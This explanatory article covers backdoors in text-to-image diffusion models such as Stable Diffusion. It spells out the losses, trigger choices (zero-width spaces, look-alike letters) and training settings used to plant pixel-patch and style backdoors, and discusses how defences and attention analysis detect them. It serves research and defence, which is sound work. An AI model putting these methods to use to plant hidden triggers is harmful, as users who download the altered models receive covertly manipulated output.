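# Pixel and Style Backdoors in Image Generators: How They Differ and How Defences Handle Each

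## How text-to-image models work and what a backdoor changes

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has built into such a model. The backdoored model responds normally to ordinary prompts, but when a prompt contains a particular character, word or phrase, called the trigger, it produces something the attacker chose in advance, called the target.

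A pixel backdoor makes the model put a fixed patch at a fixed place in an otherwise normal picture. A style backdoor changes the look of the whole picture, for example to black and white, but keeps the subject. Style backdoors are harder for some defences to handle but not for others, contrary to the common claim that they are harder to defend against in general. How a model turns a prompt into a picture helps explain why.

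### From prompt to picture

Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of models. Its design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a picture remains. Doing this on full-size images is slow and takes a lot of computing power, so Rombach and colleagues ran the process in a compressed space. An encoder shrinks an image $x$ to a smaller grid of numbers $z$, called the latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into an image.

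Version 1 of Stable Diffusion compresses each side of an image by a factor of 8, according to the copy of its documentation on GitLink, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The model does all its processing of the prompt on that grid, so even a "pixel" backdoor has to work there. A patch of 128 by 128 pixels, for example, is a block of 16 by 16 cells.

The text encoder receives the prompt. In version 1 this is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. "I love diffusion" becomes four tokens, because "diffusion" splits in two. A character that readers can't see may still get its own token, which an attacker can exploit.

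The denoiser generates the image's content. In version 1, it is an 860-million-parameter U-Net, a network that processes the grid at several resolutions. At each step, it takes the noisy latent, the step number and the text vectors, and predicts the noise in the latent. The sampling program removes some of that noise and runs the denoiser again, typically a few dozen times. The decoder then turns the finished latent into a picture.

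Text and image meet in the denoiser's cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The queries $Q$ come from the half-finished image, with one query for each position on the grid. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text vectors, with one key and one value for each token. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for how well that position fits that token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query or key, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1. Each position then receives the weighted average of the values.

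A token's cross-attention map is a grid showing the token's weight at every position. The map for the word "dog" tends to be brightest where the dog is taking shape. Stable Diffusion has cross-attention layers at grid sizes of 64, 32, 16 and 8, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes. The weights at each position add up to 1, so a trigger token can gain weight there only if other tokens lose it, and several defences look for this shift.

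### The ordinary training loss

To train the denoiser, the developer takes a picture with its caption and encodes them as a latent $z$ and text vectors $c$. The training program then draws a random step $t$ and some random noise $\epsilon$, and mixes the noise into the latent:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the early steps to nearly 0 at the late ones. Where it is 0.64, for instance, the mixture is 0.8 parts latent and 0.6 parts noise. The denoiser, written $\epsilon_\theta$, sees the mixture and has to say what the noise was. Its loss is the average squared error of that guess:

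$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2\,\right].$$

This simple form goes back to *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which dropped a weighting factor in the theoretical loss. Without that factor, nearly clean images count for less, and training concentrates on the harder, noisier ones. A model can learn to produce images by predicting noise because the clean latent can be calculated from the noisy latent and the noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats predicting the noise and predicting the clean latent as equivalent.

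The formula doesn't require $c$ to be an accurate caption, or the target on the right to be the noise that was actually added. An attacker can change either one for prompts that contain the trigger, and the losses for pixel and style backdoors both modify the formula in this way.

One more ingredient matters at generation time. A denoiser that merely takes the prompt into account tends to follow it loosely, so Stable Diffusion exaggerates the prompt's effect. The method comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. The program runs the denoiser twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one ($\varnothing$), and combines the two predictions:

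$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big).$$

Suppose the prediction at some cell is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. A guidance scale $s$ of 5 gives 0.20 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.70. Guidance requires the denoiser to make predictions without a prompt too, so the developers discard the caption for a random share of the training examples, 10% according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*. Because a trigger is part of the prompt, guidance also amplifies any difference the trigger makes to the prediction.

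Newer generators have the same overall structure but use different components. Stable Diffusion 3, which *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) introduced, uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. It is trained to predict a velocity, the direction from noise to data along a straight line, whereas older models predict the noise. It also replaces separate cross-attention layers with one joint attention operation, where image positions and text tokens can each draw on the other, as *Seg4Diff* (2025) explains. Text encoders are larger too. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux combine CLIP with a language model, T5, and Qwen-Image uses a model trained on both images and text, according to *DiTailed* (2026).

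Backdoor research has been slow to move from U-Net models to transformers. In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) still ran their main experiments on two U-Net models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL, and used two transformer models as a further check.

### Who tampers with the model, and how it reaches a user

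Most users can't afford to train a text-to-image model from scratch, so they download one. The CompVis repository *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, for example, keeps the text encoder, the U-Net and the autoencoder in separate folders. An attacker can retrain one component, leave the others unchanged and upload the full set as a clean model.

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) sets out the usual threat. The user downloads a model, tests its picture quality, and keeps it if the results are as good as advertised. The attacker therefore needs a model that performs normally without the trigger and reliably produces the target with it. Companies that outsource their training face the same risk. The attacker controls the training but does not know which prompts the victim will write.

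The user's quality test offers little protection. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) measured their backdoored models with the Fréchet inception distance, a standard score that compares generated pictures with real ones (lower is better). The clean model scored 12.97. Models with pixel backdoors scored between 13.00 and 13.44, and those with style backdoors between 13.16 and 13.25, differences too small to make a user reject a model.

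Zhai and colleagues mention that an attacker could use a backdoor to get pornographic images past a filter that checks prompts, or to make a model produce offensive or inflammatory content. They also point to a benign use, in which an owner plants a backdoor as a watermark and can later prove that a copied model is theirs. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, add that organisations use downloaded generators to make synthetic data, so the damage can spread beyond the person who typed the prompt.

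Attacks differ in which part of the model they alter. The attacker in *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) can retrain only the text encoders, and aims for a chosen content or style. BadT2I, an attack by Zhai and colleagues, retrains the denoiser and leaves the text encoder unchanged. It is the source of the pixel and style backdoors that most defences must handle.

Defence papers also make different assumptions about how much the defender knows, which greatly affects how impressive their results are. Li and colleagues assume the defender has full access to the model and a limited set of harmless prompts, but no knowledge of the backdoor. *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (2025) assumes the defender already knows the trigger phrase, which a user who has just downloaded a model does not.

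### Three targets: pixel, object and style

Zhai and colleagues chose a zero-width space as their main trigger, a character that takes up no room on the screen and has no meaning. Other attackers prefer something visible but easy to overlook. "A phôto of a dog", an example in *BlackMirror* (2026), looks like a slip of the keyboard. With their invisible character in place, Zhai and colleagues trained models towards three kinds of target:

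- **Pixel.** The model draws what the prompt asks for and puts a fixed patch of 128 by 128 pixels in the upper left corner. One of the patches was a plain image of the letter M. On a picture of 512 by 512 pixels the patch takes up a sixteenth of the area.
- **Object.** The model replaces one thing with another. "A dog sits in an opened overturned umbrella", with the trigger in front, gives a cat in an umbrella.
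- **Style.** The model behaves as if the prompt had ended in "black and white photo". Watercolour and oil painting were the other two styles.

With all three, the model still follows much of the prompt, which is not true of every backdoor. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares nine attacks, also covers attacks whose target is one fixed image. In one of its tests, the phrase "latte coffee" produces the same picture of a cat whatever else the prompt contains.

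Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model that can answer questions about images, check each triggered picture for the things in the prompt that the backdoor was not meant to change. It found about 90% of them with the BadT2I pixel backdoor and about 91% with the style backdoor. By that measure, the style backdoor harms the picture's content no more than the pixel backdoor does, although it changes the look of the whole picture.

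### Style or pattern as target, style or pattern as trigger

The names can be confusing because a pixel pattern or a style can also be the trigger. Chou and colleagues worked with diffusion models that take no prompt, so they hid the trigger in the starting noise. They added a picture of eyeglasses to the noise given to a model that generates faces. The model drew faces from plain noise, but drew one particular cat when the noise contained the eyeglasses. In this attack, the pixel pattern is the trigger and the cat is the target.

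A pattern like this is a noise trigger. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) describes another early attack, TrojDiff, which blends an entire Hello Kitty image into the noise. More recently, *TooBad* (2026) searches for a pattern that already pushes the clean model towards the target. Defences against noise triggers try to reconstruct the pattern in the noise, and they cannot be applied directly when the trigger is a word in a prompt.

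Style can also be either the trigger or the output of a backdoor. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) examines backdoors in language models that are triggered by the style of the input text, so no single word reveals the attack. In style backdoors like BadT2I's, the trigger is an ordinary character or phrase, and the style appears in the generated image.

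### How researchers keep score

The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the target. If an attacker runs 1,000 prompts with the trigger and 757 of the pictures come out in black and white, the rate is 75.7%. Zhai and colleagues reported that rate for their black-and-white style, along with 60.1% for watercolour and 64.9% for oil painting. For their three patches, the rates ranged from 88.5% to 98.8%.

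A backdoor's reported success rate depends on how the pictures are judged. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate image classifier for each kind of target. Lin and colleagues retrained the BadT2I models on Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of the original 1.4, and asked GPT-4o a yes-or-no question about each picture. They measured success rates of 99.6% for the pixel backdoor and 91.3% for the black-and-white style backdoor, which narrows the gap between the best pixel and best style results from 23 points to 8. Because the model changed along with the judging method, it is hard to say how much of the narrowing is due to the judging method.

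The rate also matters when interpreting defence results. If a quarter of triggered prompts produce normal pictures, even a very good detector that looks only at pictures will miss that quarter.

False triggering is the opposite failure, in which the target appears without the full trigger. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) defines the false trigger rate as the attack success rate on such inputs. If 200 prompts contain only part of the trigger and 6 of the resulting images show the patch, the rate is 3%. When Zhai and colleagues used "I love diffusion" as a trigger, prompts with only some of those words also produced the patch. They fixed this by adding fragments of the phrase to the harmless training prompts. Attackers want to avoid false triggering because an unexpected patch reveals the backdoor.

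The usual measure for detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each prompt a score for how suspicious it is. AUROC is the chance, on a scale from 0 to 100, that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three triggered prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The triggered prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89. Random guessing would give 50. An AUROC well below 50 means that the detector usually scores clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones.

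AUROC does not account for the choice of a cut-off, which anyone running a detector has to make. Li and colleagues set theirs using only harmless prompts, at the average score plus a multiple of the standard deviation. They tested on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts per attack, but real traffic would contain a much smaller share of triggered prompts. If 10 out of 10,000 prompts contain a trigger, a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of clean prompts raises about 500 false alarms and catches at most 10 triggered prompts.

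## How pixel and style backdoors are trained into a model

In BadT2I, Zhai and colleagues add both pixel and style backdoors to Stable Diffusion 1.4 by continuing to train its denoiser on pictures and captions from LAION, a large public collection gathered from the web. They put the trigger in front of the caption for both types. They train the pixel backdoor on altered pictures with the ordinary loss, and the style backdoor on the original pictures with an altered loss.

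### The pixel loss

The attacker pastes the patch into the upper left corner of a training picture and encodes the result as a latent $z_p$. The training program mixes in noise as usual, which gives $z_{p,t}$, and the loss is

$$L_{\text{pixel}}=\mathbb{E}_{z_p,c_{tr},\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_{p,t},t,c_{tr})-\epsilon\rVert_2^2\,\right].$$

Here $c_{tr}$ is the text vectors of the caption with the trigger in front. The correct answer is still $\epsilon$, the noise the program added. The only change is in the examples, where every picture whose caption starts with the trigger now has the same patch in the same corner.

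If one number in that corner of the latent is 0.5 in the original picture and 1.5 in the patched one, and the program draws noise of −0.5 at a step where $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, the patched picture's noisy value is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.9. A denoiser that uses the original value will estimate the noise as (0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6, or about 0.83, which is 1.33 too high. Over many pictures, the dependable way to reduce that error is to predict the patch whenever the prompt contains the trigger.

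Most of this learning presumably happens at the noisier steps, because the denoiser has to rely almost entirely on the prompt when the latent is almost pure noise. In a nearly clean latent, the patch is already visible, so the denoiser can predict the noise without the trigger.

At generation time, the backdoored denoiser predicts noise as if a patch were hidden in the starting noise, although none is. The sampling program removes the predicted noise at each step, and the patch gradually appears. The rest of the picture still follows the prompt because the training pictures matched their captions outside the corner.

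A pixel backdoor does not depend on what the model could already draw, because training with the pixel loss has to teach it a new pattern. One of the patches was a detailed landscape and another was a smiling face drawn with a few lines. It is hard to think of a phrase that would make a clean Stable Diffusion model draw exactly that landscape, at that size, in the corner of a picture of something else.

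### The style loss

A style backdoor could work the same way. The attacker could turn the training pictures black and white and pair them with triggered captions, although making convincing oil paintings out of thousands of photographs would be more trouble. Zhai and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the correct answer:

$$L_{\text{style}}=\mathbb{E}_{z,c_{tr},\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{tr})-\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c_{style})\rVert_2^2\,\right].$$

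Here $\hat\epsilon$ is a frozen copy of the clean denoiser, which acts as the teacher model. The text vectors $c_{style}$ come from the caption with style words, such as "black and white photo", added at the end. At each step, both networks receive the same latent $z_t$, which comes from an unaltered picture.

For the caption "a dog in a park", the teacher receives "a dog in a park black and white photo", while the model being trained receives the trigger followed by "a dog in a park". The loss is the squared difference between their predictions, so reducing it trains the model to respond to the trigger as the teacher responds to the style words.

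When the trigger is present, the model is trained to match the teacher's noise prediction for the caption with the style words added. Training it to predict the true noise would teach it that the trigger makes no difference, because subtracting the true noise from a noisy colour picture gives back the colour picture. The teacher's prediction differs from the true noise in a way that leaves a greyer picture. For example, if the true noise at some point is 0.40, the teacher might predict 0.38 for the plain caption and 0.30 with the style words. The model being trained then has to predict 0.30 when it receives the trigger.

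The clean model can already imitate black and white photography on request, so the style loss only teaches the model to treat the trigger as a hidden way of making that request. Because the clean model is the teacher, the backdoor can be only about as good as the clean model. If the clean model does watercolours badly for some subjects, the triggered pictures will be bad for those subjects too. Zhai and colleagues accept this limit when they plot the progress of a style backdoor, marking the clean model's score on the openly styled prompt as the ideal value.

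Object backdoors also use a teacher. To make the model draw cats when a prompt contains the trigger and the word "dog", the attacker trains on pictures of cats. The teacher receives the true caption, and the model in training receives the same caption with the trigger added and "cat" replaced by "dog".

### Keeping the model normal without the trigger

With only these losses, the model might start to put patches on everything. Both attacks therefore add the same regularisation loss, which covers ordinary pictures with ordinary captions:

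$$L_{\text{reg}}=\mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\,\right].$$

For a prompt without the trigger, the model has to reproduce what the frozen clean copy predicts. The pixel attack therefore uses a frozen copy too, but only to protect normal behaviour. The full loss is

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{backdoor}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{reg}},$$

where $L_{\text{backdoor}}$ is the pixel or the style loss. Zhai and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 throughout, which gives the two parts equal weight.

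For the style backdoor, the two parts fit together neatly. If training drove both of them to zero, the finished model would satisfy

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{tr})-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)=\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c_{style})-\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c).$$

The trigger would then shift the prediction by exactly as much as the style words shift the clean model's prediction, which in the example above is 0.30 − 0.38 = −0.08. No such equation holds for the patch. The pixel loss can't reach zero, because no network can recover random noise perfectly from a noisy picture. The two losses are therefore on different scales, and comparing them wouldn't show which backdoor the model had learned better.

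Zhai and colleagues tested how much the regularisation loss helps, but only for the pixel backdoor. They compared it with mixing patched pictures into a normal training set and using the ordinary loss for everything, and trained both versions for 4,000 steps. The version with regularisation made better ordinary pictures and reproduced the patch more accurately. With plain mixing, ordinary pictures first improved and then got worse as the share of patched examples rose.

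### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The pixel backdoors took 2,000 training steps and the style backdoors 8,000, with batches of 16 images on four A100 graphics processors. The 2,000-step run finished within two hours. The table lists the result for each target, the Fréchet inception distance (FID) on ordinary prompts, and the change in FID from the clean model's 12.97.

| Target | Training steps | Attack success rate | FID | Change in FID |
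|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch: landscape | 2,000 | 97.8% | 13.00 | +0.03 |
| Patch: line-drawn face | 2,000 | 88.5% | 13.30 | +0.33 |
| Patch: letter M | 2,000 | 98.8% | 13.44 | +0.47 |
| Style: black and white photo | 8,000 | 75.7% | 13.16 | +0.19 |
| Style: watercolour | 8,000 | 60.1% | 13.25 | +0.28 |
| Style: oil painting | 8,000 | 64.9% | 13.16 | +0.19 |

(The paper prints +0.16 for oil painting, but its own scores differ by 0.19.)

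Even the weakest patch beat the strongest style by almost 13 points, with a quarter of the training. But patches did both the most harm to ordinary pictures (the letter M) and the least (the landscape), with all three styles in between.

Zhai and colleagues tracked the style backdoors for up to 16,000 training steps and found that they stopped improving at around 8,000, while the patch backdoors levelled off at around 2,000. They conclude that diffusion models learn pixel information faster than semantic information.

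That may be right, but in this experiment the patch differs from the style in both the kind of target and the loss. A cleaner test would train the black and white style on greyscale pictures with the pixel loss. If that also took 2,000 steps, the slow learning would come from the teacher method rather than the style.

Training past the levelling-off point made ordinary pictures slightly worse with the pixel backdoor but not with the style backdoor. Zhai and colleagues suspect that the patches disrupt what the model has learned about how images normally look. This fits the two losses, since patched pictures are new data for the model, unlike the teacher's predictions.

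An experiment in the appendix of their paper provides a better-matched comparison. They planted three backdoors in a single model, each with its own trigger, over 8,000 steps with batches of 32. Training used the pixel loss 10% of the time and the object and style losses 45% of the time each. The landscape patch reached 98.1% and the black and white style 72.9%. The style scored 25 points lower despite getting four and a half times as much training as the patch, so too little training can't explain the gap, but the way the images were judged might.

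### What counts as a success

A program can check whether a pixel backdoor worked by cutting out the corner of a generated picture and comparing it with the original patch, pixel by pixel. Zhai and colleagues did this for 1,000 triggered prompts. A style backdoor can't be checked this way, because there is no single correct watercolour of a dog in a park to compare with.

For styles, they used CLIP to measure how well each triggered picture matched the prompt with the style words and the prompt without them. Pictures from a good style backdoor should score high on the styled prompt and lower on the plain one. But both prompts mention the dog and the park, so part of each score reflects the subject rather than the style.

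The success rates in the table were measured with separate classifiers, which were also trained on different data. For a patch, the classifier was trained on 10,000 real photographs, some with the patch pasted on. For a style, it was trained on pictures that the clean Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated from 10,000 captions, with and without the style words. Each classifier was more than 95% accurate at its own task, but the tasks are not equally hard. A patch is usually either present or absent, whereas a photograph with most of its colour removed could be counted as having the style or not, depending on the classifier.

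Still, classifier error can't explain the whole gap. The style classifier told the clean model's styled pictures from its plain ones more than 95% of the time. If the two groups were the same size, it recognised at least 90% of the styled pictures, so a backdoor that copied its teacher perfectly should have scored around 90% or more with the same classifier. The real backdoors scored between 60% and 76%, so they had not fully learned to copy the teacher.

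### The other route: altering only the text encoder

An attacker can add a style backdoor without changing the denoiser. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) retrained only the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their method needs a collection of captions but no images. A hundred training steps took about 100 seconds on one V100 GPU.

They describe two attacks. In the target prompt attack, the trigger replaces the whole description with a fixed one, such as "A photo of Rick Astley dancing". In the target attribute attack, the trigger adds an attribute to the description and leaves the rest unchanged. Of the 35 attributes they list, 20 are styles, such as black and white photography or Rembrandt, and the others are details such as a hat or a moustache.

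The training again uses a frozen teacher, which this time is a copy of the clean text encoder, $E$. The encoder in training is $\tilde E$, and the backdoor loss over a batch of captions $X$ is

$$L_{\text{backdoor}}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v\in X} d\big(E(y_v),\,\tilde E(v\oplus\tau)\big).$$

The term $v\oplus\tau$ is a caption containing the trigger, and $y_v$ is the description the attacker wants in its place. The function $d$ measures how far apart the two sets of text vectors are. Struppek and colleagues used the negative cosine similarity, which is lowest when the vectors point the same way, and reported that the choice of measure isn't crucial.

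$y_v$ is the same for every caption in the target prompt attack but changes with the caption in the attribute attack. Many of the triggers are letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, so the trigger sits inside a word, and the style words replace that word. If the trigger is in the last word of "a dog in a park", the teacher receives "a dog in a black and white photo". This would remove the park, so the prompts for the example pictures had an extra keyword added at the end to carry the trigger, which kept the original subject.

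A utility loss serves the same purpose as BadT2I's regularisation. It has the same form as the backdoor loss, but both encoders receive the same clean caption. The total loss is the utility loss plus 0.1 times the backdoor loss.

Struppek and colleagues' attack and BadT2I's style loss both make the trigger stand in for words that the clean model has already learned. BadT2I matches the predictions of two denoisers at every noise level, while Struppek and colleagues match the text vectors before image generation begins. If the text vectors matched perfectly, the untouched denoiser would receive the same input as it does for an openly styled prompt, and it would produce the same picture from the same starting noise.

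This method suits patches poorly because it steers the text vectors towards those of a real description, and it has no target unless some description makes the clean model draw the patch. Zhai and colleagues argue more broadly that an attack on the text encoder leaves the diffusion process unchanged, and so has limited power to tamper with images. Their objection is fair for patches but hardly matters for a style the model can already produce.

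One encoder can also hold many attribute backdoors without weakening them much. Struppek and colleagues planted up to 32 backdoors in one encoder. As the number grew, the measured strength of the attack fell for target prompt backdoors but barely changed for attribute backdoors.

Measuring success was harder. Struppek and colleagues doubted that an attack success rate could describe these backdoors well, and used a z-score for the target prompt attack instead:

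$$z=\frac{\mu_{\text{triggered}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\text{triggered}}$ is the average similarity between the text vectors of different prompts containing the trigger. The other two terms are the average and the variance of the similarity for the same prompts without the trigger. When a trigger replaces the whole description, prompts about dogs and prompts about pizzas get nearly the same vectors, and the z-score is high. A good style backdoor keeps those vectors different, so a low score could mean the attack worked. Struppek and colleagues therefore don't apply the z-score to attributes.

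They scored finished pictures against their targets only for the target prompt attack. For the attribute attack, they measured how similar the triggered text vectors were to the intended ones, before the denoiser had drawn anything. Their evidence that the styles appear in the pictures is a set of examples, which look convincing but don't show how often the attack works. They also mention failures, mostly with subjects with a very distinctive appearance, such as celebrities, whose look the trigger sometimes did little to change.

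### The gap under a common judge

Lin and colleagues object to BadT2I's use of separate classifiers. Their benchmark uses GPT-4o as the judge. It also covers the text-encoder attack and includes Stable Diffusion 2.0 as well as 1.5.

| Backdoor | Success on version 1.5 | Success on version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I patch | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| BadT2I black and white style | 91.3% | 89.8% |
| Text-encoder black and white style | 96.3% | 95.5% |

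On version 1.5, the patch backdoor still scores highest, but the text-encoder style backdoor is only about 3 points behind it and 5 points ahead of BadT2I's style backdoor. Since the text-encoder method produces the same look more reliably, much of the remaining gap seems to come from how BadT2I trains its style backdoor, at least for black and white.

On version 2.0 the order reverses, with both styles more than 20 points ahead of the patch. However, two figures in the patch's row for version 2.0 are identical to figures in another attack's row, so there may have been a copying error. The patch's 67.7% is too unreliable to support a claim that newer models resist patches.

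Using GPT-4o to judge both kinds of attack doesn't make the comparison fully fair either, because the question differs for each target, and a patch may be easier or harder to spot than a style. Lin and colleagues warn that most of their measures allow comparisons only between attacks with the same kind of target.

The benchmark also tested only one style, black and white. This is probably the easiest style to judge, since a picture either has colour or doesn't. In BadT2I's own results, it scored 11 to 16 points higher than the other two styles, watercolour and oil painting. The benchmark doesn't show whether those two would recover under GPT-4o as black and white did.

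### Newer models

Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, T5 and two CLIP models, so an attacker who targets them has to decide how many to alter. *Tuning Just Enough* compares the combinations. A style backdoor needed only the two CLIP encoders. Swapping one object for another often required altering just one encoder, usually CLIP-G. Replacing the whole description required altering all three.

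A likely reason is that an untouched T5 still passes the original description to the denoiser. This defeats an attack that has to erase the description, but it doesn't interfere with a style backdoor, which is meant to keep the subject.

The attack also changes less than 0.2% of the parameters, yet it works as well as retraining all of them and does not reduce quality on clean prompts. Having more text encoders therefore gives little protection against a style backdoor.

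It is less clear how well BadT2I's own losses would work on such a model. Neither loss depends on a U-Net. For a model that predicts velocity, the pixel loss could use the velocity of the patched example as its target, and the style loss could use the teacher's predicted velocity. Zhai and colleagues expected their method to work on other text-to-image diffusion models, but they tested it only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and versions 1.5 and 2.0 in the benchmark are also U-Net models. Those results don't show whether a transformer would also learn a patch in a quarter of the steps it needs for a style.

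## What each trigger does inside the model

The trigger in a pixel backdoor has to affect only one corner of the picture, while the trigger in a style backdoor has to affect all of it. Zhai and colleagues looked for this difference in the denoiser's cross-attention. They gave the same triggered prompt, "A dog runs across the field", to models with pixel, object and style backdoors, and plotted the trigger's attention map in each.

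In the pixel model, whose target was the landscape patch, the trigger's attention concentrated on the patch. In the style model, trained on black and white, the attention spread over the whole picture. In the object model, it concentrated on the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the nose, whiskers and ears.

This figure is the most direct evidence of how the two backdoors differ inside the model, but it covers only one prompt, one patch and one style, and gives no numbers. Lin and colleagues later published maps for the same three kinds of backdoor on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but they also used a single prompt ("a dog sitting on the sofa") and didn't measure how widely the trigger's attention spread.

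### An idealised patch and an idealised style

A simplified example shows how large the difference could be. BadT2I's patch covers one sixteenth of the picture, so on a 16 by 16 attention map it fills a 4 by 4 block, or 16 of the 256 cells.

Raw attention weights add up to 1 at each position, not across the picture, so describing how one word's attention spreads requires dividing its map by the map's total. The resulting 256 values $p_i$ add up to 1, so their average is 1/256.

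Suppose all of the trigger's attention falls evenly on the patch. Each of the 16 patch cells then has 1/16, which is 16 times the average, and the other 240 cells have nothing. Entropy measures the spread:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{256}p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

The entropy of the attention map is 0 bits when a single cell has all the attention, and it rises as the attention spreads. For the patch, it is $\log_2 16$, or 4 bits. An ideal style trigger gives every cell 1/256 of the attention, so its entropy is $\log_2 256$, or 8 bits, the maximum for a map of this size.

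A defender might try to find the affected region by keeping only the cells with more than twice the average. This selects exactly the right 16 cells for the patch but none for the style. Changing the threshold doesn't help with the style, because any threshold above the average selects nothing and any below it selects the whole picture. A repair method that masks the affected region would therefore have no specific area to mask for the style.

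The difference in entropy is 4 bits at any map size because the patch always covers a sixteenth of the picture. On an 8 by 8 map the entropies are 2 and 6 bits, and on a 64 by 64 map they are 8 and 12.

Real maps are messier. If only half of the trigger's attention lands on the patch and the rest spreads evenly over the other 240 cells, the entropy rises to about 6.95 bits, much closer to the ideal style trigger's value than to the ideal patch trigger's. But each patch cell still has 8 times the average attention, and every other cell has about half the average, so the same threshold still separates the patch exactly. High entropy alone doesn't mean a region is hard to find.

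A real style map wouldn't be perfectly flat. If it were slightly brighter on the dog, a threshold just above the average would select the dog but not the field behind it, even though both had lost their colour.

### What an attention map leaves out

Later studies have measured attention over many more prompts, but to answer different questions. In their work on normal diffusion dynamics, Li and colleagues compared 500 prompts with and without the trigger for each of five attacks, including BadT2I. One quantity their detector uses is also an attention entropy, but they calculate it over the words at each position and then average over positions. It therefore measures whether a position draws on few or many words, rather than whether a word acts on a small or large region.

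Li and colleagues also calculate each word's average weight over the whole picture. A patch trigger that took all the weight in a corner covering a sixteenth of the picture, and none elsewhere, would have the same average as a style trigger that took a sixteenth of the weight at every position. The average can therefore show that a trigger draws a lot of attention, but not where. Li and colleagues don't give separate results for patches and styles, so we can't tell from their data whether the pattern in Zhai and colleagues' figure is typical.

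Even a perfect attention map would show only where the trigger acts. *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) explains that the keys and queries control where a word acts, while the values control the shape and appearance of what it adds. Two triggers with identical maps could therefore have quite different effects.

Within one attention head, the trigger has a single value vector, and every position that attends to the trigger receives a scaled copy of that vector. This suits the black-and-white backdoor, which needs roughly the same change (less colour) everywhere. A detailed landscape needs different content at the top and bottom of the patch, so one vector is not enough. Presumably several heads and layers work together to draw the landscape, and attention to the trigger mainly marks where it goes.

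The trigger's own map may also miss part of its influence. CLIP's text encoder builds each token's vector from that token and the ones before it. BadT2I's trigger comes first, so every later token can carry some information about it, including the special token that marks the end of the text. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that this end token's attention fades more slowly during generation when the prompt contains a trigger. A trigger with a narrow map could therefore still affect other parts of the picture through later tokens.

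The trigger can change the maps of other words too. *T2IShield* (2024) found that a trigger can "assimilate" the other tokens, making their maps resemble one another. Lin and colleagues saw this clearly when the target was one fixed image, but the words' maps remained distinguishable with other kinds of target. Distinguishable maps make sense for both patches and styles, since the model still has to use the word "dog" to draw a dog in the right place.

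### Which layers set the style

There is more research on how clean models handle style. The most direct method is to change the input to individual layers and see how the picture changes. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) does this with cross-attention layers. Most layers receive a prompt that names an object and an artist's style, while a few receive the same prompt with "painting" in place of the artist's name. If the artist's style disappears, those few layers were responsible for it.

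In several open models, a very small fraction of the cross-attention layers was enough to control style. The same was true of objects and factual knowledge. So in these models, a property that covers the whole picture, such as style, can depend on only a few layers.

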